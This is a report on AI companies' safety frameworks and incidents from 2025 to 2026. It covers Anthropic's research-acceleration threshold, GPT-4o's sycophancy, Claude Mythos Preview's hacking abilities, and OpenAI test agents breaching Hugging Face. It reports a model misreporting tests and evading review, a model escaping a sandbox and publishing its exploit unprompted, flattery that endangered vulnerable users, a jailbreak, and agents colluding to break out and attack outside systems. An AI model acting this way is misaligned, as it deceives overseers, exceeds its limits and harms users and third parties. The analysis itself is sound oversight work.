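A model reaches the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It also reaches the threshold if Anthropic can "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal pace, as long as automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

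Doubling the pace means making two ordinary years' progress in one. In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined factor of 9. At double the pace, the factor would be 9², or 81.

In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 met neither condition. The model had claimed to have run tests it hadn't run, and had once tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Its capabilities had also not risen fast enough above the earlier trend. By August the best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to register further improvement. The second Risk Report, published that month, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two.

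METR examined an unredacted version along with other private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an implied acceleration of 1.97 times from the private report's figures. In the policy's example, that would mean a yearly improvement of about 76 times instead of 81, a difference too small for any available measurement to detect reliably.

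Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that it had done so by November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's summary.

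Anthropic then changed its assessment in filings for its planned share offering. As Zinner recounts, the company warned in the first filing, on 26 October, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that this model did not appear to meet the threshold.

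The hazard had been on Anthropic's list for two years, and the company had better data on it than anyone else, yet it missed an acceleration while it was happening. Evidence about the pace of research arrives late because a new model's scores reflect work done months earlier. Letting the company act on what it expects is a sensible response to that delay, but it also makes the finding harder to check, since Anthropic has not said which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

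The timing gives some support to the argument about incentives. Anthropic declared this threshold met only after it had removed the implied pause, and the declaration committed it mainly to security research, closer monitoring and more reporting. The case shows that a threshold that is easier to declare met also restricts the company less, though a single case can't show that Anthropic would have stayed silent under the old policy.

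On 30 November, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the purpose was to improve alignment and the security of model weights, and that no specific incident had prompted the delay. According to the same article, Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects including alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

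Anthropic's plan for the research threshold called for neither step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Amodei (2026) still describes stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but proposes laws that would include speed limits on AI systems improving their successors. For now the limit is voluntary. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the six-week delay if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January.

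## OpenAI's tracked risks and the sycophantic GPT-4o update

Anthropic struggled to decide whether its models had crossed thresholds for hazards already in its policy, but OpenAI ran into trouble in April 2025 with a hazard that its safety framework did not cover. An update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and went along with their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's staff had discussed this danger for some time, but none of the tests a model had to pass before release measured it.

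### How a hazard gets onto OpenAI's list

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025, nine days before the update began. It addresses "severe harm", which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If an ability could cause harm on that scale and meets five criteria, OpenAI makes it a "Tracked Category", tests new models for it and prepares safeguards. If the ability misses some of the criteria, OpenAI may make it a "Research Category" and work on better threat models and tests.

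Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical could create a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

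Like the Frontier Model Forum's criteria, these five fit a weapon or a cyberattack better than a harm that builds slowly across many users, such as a chatbot fostering emotional dependence and reinforcing false beliefs over months of conversation.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | The slow harm |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the AI ability to severe harm | Probably passes, since a vulnerable person may act on bad encouragement |
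| Measurable | Capability tests that closely track the potential for harm | Doubtful, because the danger depends on how the model tends to behave and who is using it |
| Severe | A plausible way for the ability to cause severe harm | Could pass if many small harms count together, but hard to demonstrate |
| Net new | An outcome that people could not achieve at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Arguable, since flatterers and addictive apps are old but a tireless personal companion is not |
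| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Mostly fails, because the harm is gradual and the company can withdraw the model |

Sycophancy could meet the severity requirement even if it harmed only a tiny share of users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users that spring, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the chatbot gravely harmed one in 100,000 of them over a year, that would be 5,000 people, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. This rate is hypothetical, and the real one would be very hard to measure. Some users would have suffered grave harm without the chatbot, so researchers would need a large comparison group to detect the difference.

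The last criterion is the main barrier. It makes sense to prepare most carefully for harms that nobody can undo, since a company can fix other problems as they arise, but only if somebody notices them. Slow harms are easy to miss, and withdrawing a model does not undo a user's death or breakdown.

The April 2025 version tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It listed five other hazards as research categories: acting autonomously over long periods, deliberately underperforming in tests, surviving and spreading without human help, undermining safeguards, and helping to create nuclear or radiological weapons.

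OpenAI dropped persuasion, which it had previously tracked, from the framework. It said that many of the challenges needed society-wide solutions and that the category did not fit its criteria, but it did not say which criteria persuasion failed. It planned to deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some AI safety and security experts praised the new framework's clearer categories and attention to emerging threats, while others had concerns about the changes.

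Keeping persuasion on its list of tracked risks would probably not have helped OpenAI catch GPT-4o's sycophancy. A persuasion test typically measures whether a model can change people's minds, but a sycophantic model mostly reinforces what they already think. The framework also applied mainly to new frontier models and to updates that might make a model much more capable. An update that changed a model's personality without greatly improving its capabilities could fall outside it.

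### The framework in late 2026

The framework still tracked the same three categories in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts the model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical capabilities, and below High for self-improvement.

In 2025, OpenAI said it expected to revise the framework before any model reached a Critical level. In August 2026, it was rewriting the framework because Astra was approaching such a level, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

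OpenAI has also written a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, as the EU's Code of Practice does, but treats the subject as "exploratory". It sets levels for its other three categories but not for manipulation, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

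This second document would not obviously cover sycophancy either. Its examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, but nobody intended GPT-4o to manipulate anyone. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. This threshold is much lower than thousands of deaths, but harm spread over many separate conversations might never meet it.

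### How the GPT-4o update passed its checks

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data.

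Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably pushed the model further towards agreeing with them. In some cases, the model's memory of past conversations made the effect worse.

| Check before release | Result |
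|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly of direct harm by malicious users | Did not stop the release |
| Trial with a small number of ChatGPT users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off" |
| Test for sycophancy | None |

The uneasy testers did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a vague objection from experienced testers outweighed good metrics. It released the update, and a week later called this "the wrong call".

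OpenAI lacked a sycophancy test for several reasons. The safety tests that could block a release focused on deliberate misuse, but a sycophantic model can harm a user who has no bad intentions. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance and how models mirror their users, but this work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI also said it had been slow to recognise how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

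The Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. As in most of the chemical accidents that CSB studied, people in the organisation knew of the hazard, but it was missing from the list that determined what to check.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial used the same kind of rating as one of its measures of success, so a model that had learned to please people would do well. The trial also measured averages, which can hide serious harm to a few people. If 7 in every 10,000 users were in a mental-health crisis, their ratings would barely change the average.

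### Five days in April

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

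Besides praising users excessively, the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions, OpenAI said. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

OpenAI responded quickly and effectively. It could identify the problem within days because the change was sudden and many users complained. If the model had become slightly more flattering with each of ten updates, there might have been no single point at which the problem became obvious.

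Users often discover problems that developers miss. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1* compares evaluators to people hunting for Easter eggs without knowing how many there are. Waiting for users to find the remaining problems is a reasonable way to learn about odd or annoying behaviour, but it is harder to defend when the behaviour may encourage someone to stop eating.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even if the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. The second promise is more useful for unlisted hazards, because it lets testers' concerns count before anyone has built a test. It is also harder for outsiders to check, because OpenAI promised to publish the known limitations of its updates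 but not its testers' objections.

### Emotional reliance and mental-health crises

The later evidence concerns ChatGPT in general, not just the few days of the April update. A month before that update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with about 1,000 people. Those who used the chatbot more tended to report more loneliness and emotional dependence, but lonely people may have used it more.

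On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* says the company worked with more than 170 mental-health experts and reduced by 65–80% the responses that fell short of its desired behaviour. In a blog post published with the addendum later that month, OpenAI estimated how many users showed certain warning signs in a given week.

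| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Number per 500 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 |

These estimates are rough because such conversations are rare and hard to identify reliably. They also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's problems. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are ill or suicidal, and some of them may have received good advice. But at this scale, even a small change in how the model handles such conversations can affect many people, and an average satisfaction score is a poor way to detect it.

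Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility in response to a wrongful-death lawsuit over a US teenager and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. Neither the lawsuit nor the denial can establish how often a chatbot makes a crisis worse.

OpenAI introduced two sets of tests with the October update. One checks for responses that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and the other checks how the model responds to possible signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. Another AI model grades the answers against OpenAI's policies. OpenAI used the tests to compare the August and October versions of its default model. It built them around cases that its existing models handled imperfectly, so the failure rate on the tests is a poor estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

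By September 2026 OpenAI had made these tests more realistic. In the tests for Astra, a simulated user keeps responding to the model, and a grader checks all of the model's replies instead of only the last. This is an improvement because a model may give a sensible first answer and then gradually give in to a persistent user. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessor on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

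Still, these simulations test a model's replies but not how they affect users. A model could follow the policy in every message while somebody spends eight hours a day talking to it instead of seeing friends. Researchers would have to follow users over time to find out whether that person is worse off.

### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that a model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, causing additional harm on a severe scale.

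Google DeepMind told reporters that it had developed a set of manipulation tests that includes experiments with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Such experiments are slower than automated tests, but they can measure whether a conversation changes what someone believes or does. The two companies' decisions show that whether a hazard counts as measurable and plausible is partly a matter of judgement. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not belong in its framework, while Google DeepMind found a way to include the closely related danger of manipulation.

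In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" for harms that are significant but not severe. If a model reaches one, the company has to assess the remaining risk and decide whether it is acceptable, but does not have to write the safety case that a severe-harm threshold requires. This could be a good way to handle harms like emotional reliance, which deserve attention well before they reach catastrophic scale.

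But so far, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets these lower levels only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for models that could evade basic oversight. Manipulation has only the severe-harm threshold, which Google calls exploratory. Google says it may add lower levels for other risks as its understanding develops.

The manipulation threshold would also have fit the GPT-4o update poorly, because it covers misuse, and no user or outside group was misusing GPT-4o to manipulate others. Google requires a new assessment of an updated model only if the model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and this could undermine the earlier case for accepting its risks. A change of personality might meet neither condition.

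### Twelve frameworks and the search for unknown risks

Google says it continues to look for other areas of severe risk, but neither it nor its competitors commit to a definite method for finding them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study, gave the twelve company frameworks a median overall score of 18%, and every company scored between 0% and 10% on whether it has a process for identifying unknown risks. One such process is open-ended red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangers that nobody specified beforehand.

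The researchers gave 0% to frameworks that did not mention the subject and 10% to those that barely acknowledged it. Amazon and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, suggested that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks". None described an explicit effort to discover kinds of danger not already on its list.

One researcher graded the frameworks on identifying risks, and two others then checked the scores for consistency. The researchers compared each framework with a checklist for each criterion and gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will". They published their reasons and the supporting quotations, so readers can dispute a particular score. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which is a possible conflict of interest.

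A company with a low score may still look for unknown risks, because the study graded only the safety frameworks and did not count relevant work described elsewhere. Anthropic published an account of open-ended red-teaming in 2022, and OpenAI said in its account of the GPT-4o update that it red-teamed frontier models partly to uncover new risks. But a company can drop a practice that its framework does not require, and outsiders may never find out.

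OpenAI had the highest overall score for identifying risks, at 32%, partly because it published its five criteria and divided the dangers of autonomous AI into several categories. The researchers criticised it for not explaining how the hazards it excluded failed those criteria. Its brief explanation for dropping persuasion does not say how persuasion failed them.

A different result is more relevant to what happened in April 2025. No company scored above 10% for committing to use red-teaming findings in its models of how harm might occur. OpenAI's testers did notice something odd about GPT-4o, but the company had no rule for acting on their unease, so an extra round of open-ended testing might only have produced more of it.

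### Whether ordinary product tests are enough

OpenAI has a good case for keeping sycophancy out of a framework about catastrophes. A company that has to prevent biological attacks should not divide its most senior safety staff's attention among every flaw a chatbot may develop. The framework's strongest measures, such as protecting model weights from theft or halting development, would do little to stop flattery. The framework also says that OpenAI's other safety work covers many less severe harms.

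Product-safety tests are probably a better way to handle this risk. OpenAI can run them on every update, including those too small to count as a new frontier model. Mental health specialists can design them, and the company can correct a bad result by retraining the model. OpenAI's newer tests do much of this, and its decision to let behavioural problems block a release addresses the most obvious failure of April 2025.

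But moving a hazard to another set of tests does not by itself determine who can stop a release, or on what evidence. The Preparedness Framework names the decision-makers and specifies what must happen when a model crosses a threshold. The Astra system card compares the model with its predecessor on emotional reliance and mental health but does not give a score that would have prevented its release, and a model can improve on its predecessor without being good enough.

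Product tests can also have gaps. OpenAI's tests in early 2025 covered suicide and health questions but not sycophancy, and it added tests for dependence and delusions six months after the GPT-4o update. A company needs a way to notice harms that neither its framework nor its current product tests cover.

Finally, harm that accumulates slowly can become severe. OpenAI's definition of severe harm sets no time limit, so thousands of grave injuries spread over several years could qualify. Someone would have to count the injuries and reconsider whether to keep the hazard outside the framework. The framework provides for regular reviews of its tracked categories, but it does not specify who would count injuries from a hazard it excludes.

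## Claude Mythos Preview: a release held back over cyberattack risk

OpenAI released a sycophantic model because none of its checks was designed to stop one. A year later, in April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's scaling policy did not require this restriction, and the company had removed cyberattacks from the policy six weeks earlier.

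### How cyber operations left the policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed only one ability that might need stronger safeguards but had no threshold yet. This was "Cyber Operations", which meant significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks. Anthropic's examples were discovering new chains of zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed), developing complex malware and running large intrusions that are hard to detect.

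Anthropic waited because the same abilities also help defenders, so stronger safeguards might turn out to be unnecessary by the time models had those abilities. Meanwhile, the company would consult experts, test its models before or after release, and consider releasing the most capable ones in phases or giving some users more access than others.

Version 3.0 dropped the entry on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think cyber risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That would fit the policy's very high bar for "catastrophic risk", which covers dangers such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. For legal compliance, Anthropic has a separate framework with a much lower bar, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack could easily pass the lower bar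 without coming near the higher one.

On the same day, Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview. The company already had signs from training that the model would be very capable. The timing looks awkward, but it does not show that the company removed the entry because of the model.

On 2 April, Anthropic published version 3.1, which clarified that the company could still pause whenever it chose. Five days later, it announced the restriction on Mythos Preview.

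### What the tests found

By then, Anthropic's usual hacking tests were too easy to be informative. Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 puzzles Anthropic used from Cybench, a public benchmark, in all ten attempts. It also reproduced known flaws in real software from brief descriptions in 83% of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Another test used flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since fixed. The model received 50 groups of crashes and had to turn one into an attack that ran code of its choosing. Mythos Preview could do this reliably, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred earlier attempts. But nearly all the successful runs relied on the same two flaws. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct flaws and Opus 4.6 only one. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that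 confines malicious code, so a successful run did not produce a working attack on an ordinary user.

Outside testers found that the model could complete a simulated company network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. No other frontier model had done this. But the network was poorly secured and nobody was defending it. The model failed in a simulation of industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so these results may understate its ability.

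The most worrying evidence was that the model, with little human guidance, found zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers and in many cases wrote working exploits for them.

An early version also showed that such skills can cause trouble without a malicious user. A tester told it to try to escape a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. The model's weights were not stored in the sandbox, and Anthropic says the model did not show that it could reach them.

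### Project Glasswing

Anthropic attributed its decision largely to the model's cyber abilities, which could help attackers as much as defenders if anyone could use them. It wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic also assessed the model against the dangers that the policy did name, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low.

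Instead of releasing the model, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to organisations that maintain important software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes it as a consortium for strengthening existing code, with members including Amazon Web Services. Members could use the model only for cybersecurity. The project was meant to let them find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model.

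Anthropic monitored three kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Example | Plan for models on general release |
|---|---|---|
| Almost never legitimate | Writing a computer worm | Block |
| Sometimes legitimate but very dangerous | Developing an exploit | Block in many or most cases |
| Usually legitimate | Looking for flaws | Monitor |

For Glasswing members, it monitored all three but blocked none, because defenders need to do some of the same things as attackers. The main safeguards were therefore the choice of members and the contract they signed.

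The programme was meant to warn defenders, but that contract's confidentiality terms stopped members from sharing some information about vulnerabilities with other trusted organisations, according to the Office of Rep. Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*. Anthropic changed its position after the congressman objected.

### Fable 5 and the June shutdown

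Nine weeks after announcing the restriction, Anthropic released Fable 5, a filtered model of the same class, and limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners. This was roughly the phased release suggested in the deleted policy entry.

It lasted three days, until the US government forced Anthropic to take both models offline on 12 June (Hersman, *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, 2026). The Commerce Department used its export control powers to order the company to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

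The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Amazon had found one that let Fable write "proofs of concept", programs that demonstrate how to exploit a flaw, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Security teams write them to understand and fix flaws, but attackers can use them too. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw Amazon's findings, said the prompts supported defensive work and did not involve mass exploitation. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow.

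Both sides had a reasonable concern. If Anthropic was right in April that these abilities were too dangerous for general release, a hole in the filters mattered. But every filter has holes, and neither Anthropic nor the government had published a standard for how large a hole would justify a shutdown. Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went. At about the same time, the government set up a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models before release, but it does not settle which findings should stop a release.

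### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. These flaws are mathematical, so they have existed for as long as the methods have. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

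Neither company's safety framework clearly names this hazard. Anthropic's current policy has no cyber category, and the examples in its deleted cyber entry were exploits, malware and intrusions. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity, and a broad reading of that category could include breaking encryption. Both companies nonetheless say they test what their models can do in cryptography before releasing them, partly to give defenders time to act.

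Even a threshold for code-breaking would have covered only part of the problem. Safeguards in these frameworks mostly control access to a model, but here the discovery itself is dangerous because anyone who learns the method may be able to use it without the model. The H5N1 papers might similarly have helped someone with no access to the original laboratories.

A researcher who finds a software flaw normally tells the software's maker, waits for a fix and then publishes. This procedure doesn't work well for a mathematical weakness in a method that many products share, because no single maker can fix it and telling all of them would be close to telling everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

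Anthropic had been more open about two other cryptographic findings that year. Its handling of the three suggests an informal rule of disclosing less when more systems are at risk.

| Finding | Danger to systems in use | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| July: attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher | None | Described both attacks publicly |
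| November: theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, used in new standards designed to resist quantum computers | No practical effect today | Told outside cryptographers and the US government, then published |
| December: weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet | Real but not immediate | Told the US government, confirmed that the weaknesses exist and withheld the methods |

Anthropic explained in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that the July attacks affected no production systems. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported the November finding in *Feds*.

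The public learned about the December finding in pieces. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods. The same day, eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed a faster transition in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), without mentioning that two of them had found the weaknesses.

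Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had heard about the discovery from the US through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. His confirmation supports the companies' account, but it came from another government agency, and outside experts still cannot check the details.

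Withholding the methods was probably right, because organisations can follow the recommended remedy, moving to new standards that do not share these weaknesses, without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old methods. But secrecy also has drawbacks. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that the lack of detail led to increasingly dire speculation, including that RSA, a very widely used method, was completely broken. Organisations also can't tell which of their systems to replace first. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and changing the encryption now won't protect data they have already copied.

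The US government is an obvious first choice to tell about such a discovery, since it can coordinate a response and brief its allies. But the NSA, which spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, can benefit from a weakness that stays secret. The joint statement mentions no other government, and the companies published no rule for deciding whom to tell.

Both companies say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. In practice, they are treating such help as a hazard, but they announced the change in a press statement rather than as a threshold in a safety framework.

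### Judgement in place of a threshold

The decision to hold back Mythos Preview can be read as a success for judgement rather than preset thresholds. Anthropic saw a danger that its policy did not cover and acted within weeks, without waiting to amend the policy. A threshold written a year or two earlier might have relied on hacking puzzles that the model made obsolete. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi contrasts the decision with OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. OpenAI acted from general caution about what the model might do, whereas Anthropic had found specific flaws that attackers could use.

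The less favourable reading is that the public had nothing to rely on. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, it would apparently have broken no commitment about cyberattacks, and another developer with the same results could have done the same. In a discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one reading of the system card's footnote is that the scaling policy failed to control the release. A commenter replies that the policy may be meant for other dangers. Both can be true, but if the policy doesn't cover cyberattacks, people can't use it to predict what Anthropic will do next time.

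Critics can check a company's conduct against a written commitment. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that the company was late with a risk discussion that its policy required. Outsiders can test this claim by comparing the policy's deadline with what Anthropic did. They could not check the release decision in the same way, because there was no rule to compare it with.

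The favourable reading is also weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had already described zero-day exploits in its policy in 2025 and had even suggested limiting access. It could have kept the entry and promised, for example, not to release a model generally without effective safeguards if the model could find and exploit new flaws in major operating systems. That promise would have needed no benchmark and would have led to roughly the same decision in April. The cryptographic weaknesses are a better argument for discretion, since it is hard to write a useful rule about whom to tell of a discovery before anyone has made it.

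The restriction was also a fairly mild test of whether Anthropic would act without a rule requiring it to. Anthropic's partners could still use the model, and a filtered model of the same class was on sale two months later. A company relying on its own judgement might be less likely to make the safe choice if that meant keeping a flagship product off the market for a year.

OpenAI did have a cyber threshold, but its plan was similar to Anthropic's earlier arrangement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When Astra reached the Critical level in September 2026, OpenAI planned to release it broadly but at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

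The companies differed in what they owed the public. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at the Critical level even during development, so outsiders can ask whether they were in place and good enough. That is an advantage, though OpenAI was rewriting the framework as Astra approached that level. A threshold based on what a model can do would also be easier to apply to the April findings than Google DeepMind's, which depends on how much additional harm a model would cause. A model like Mythos Preview might not cross Google DeepMind's threshold if the company expected defenders to fix flaws quickly.

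As of July 2026, three months after the restriction, the table of thresholds in Anthropic's policy still had no entry for cyberattacks.

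## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because people might use it for attacks. Three months later, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems with no malicious user involved. OpenAI had not released the model chiefly responsible and was testing its hacking ability when the break-in happened. The incident challenges two assumptions behind the containment approach, that testing comes before harm and that the hazard belongs to the single model under test.

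### A hacking test with many unsolved tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks for AI agents, which are models that can use software tools and work with little supervision. In each task, the agent receives a program with a particular flaw and has to turn that flaw into a working attack. It proves the attack worked by retrieving a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. It ran the test without the filters that normally block hacking requests, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do.

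OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. But the sandboxes shared an internal service from which agents could install software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

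The agents rarely gave up, which became a problem because some tasks probably had no solution. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The longer OpenAI let the agents reason, the more likely they were to start probing the sandbox.

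### From a message board to a break-in

On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task used the shared service to leave a request for help, and other agents found it. METR estimates that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board by 13 July. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Of 533 agents already active on the board as the attack took off, more than 90% joined it.

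The agents reached the internet through a flaw in the shared service. They found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, then exploited flaws in the platform's software to get further in. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into a system belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and a user's account on another service.

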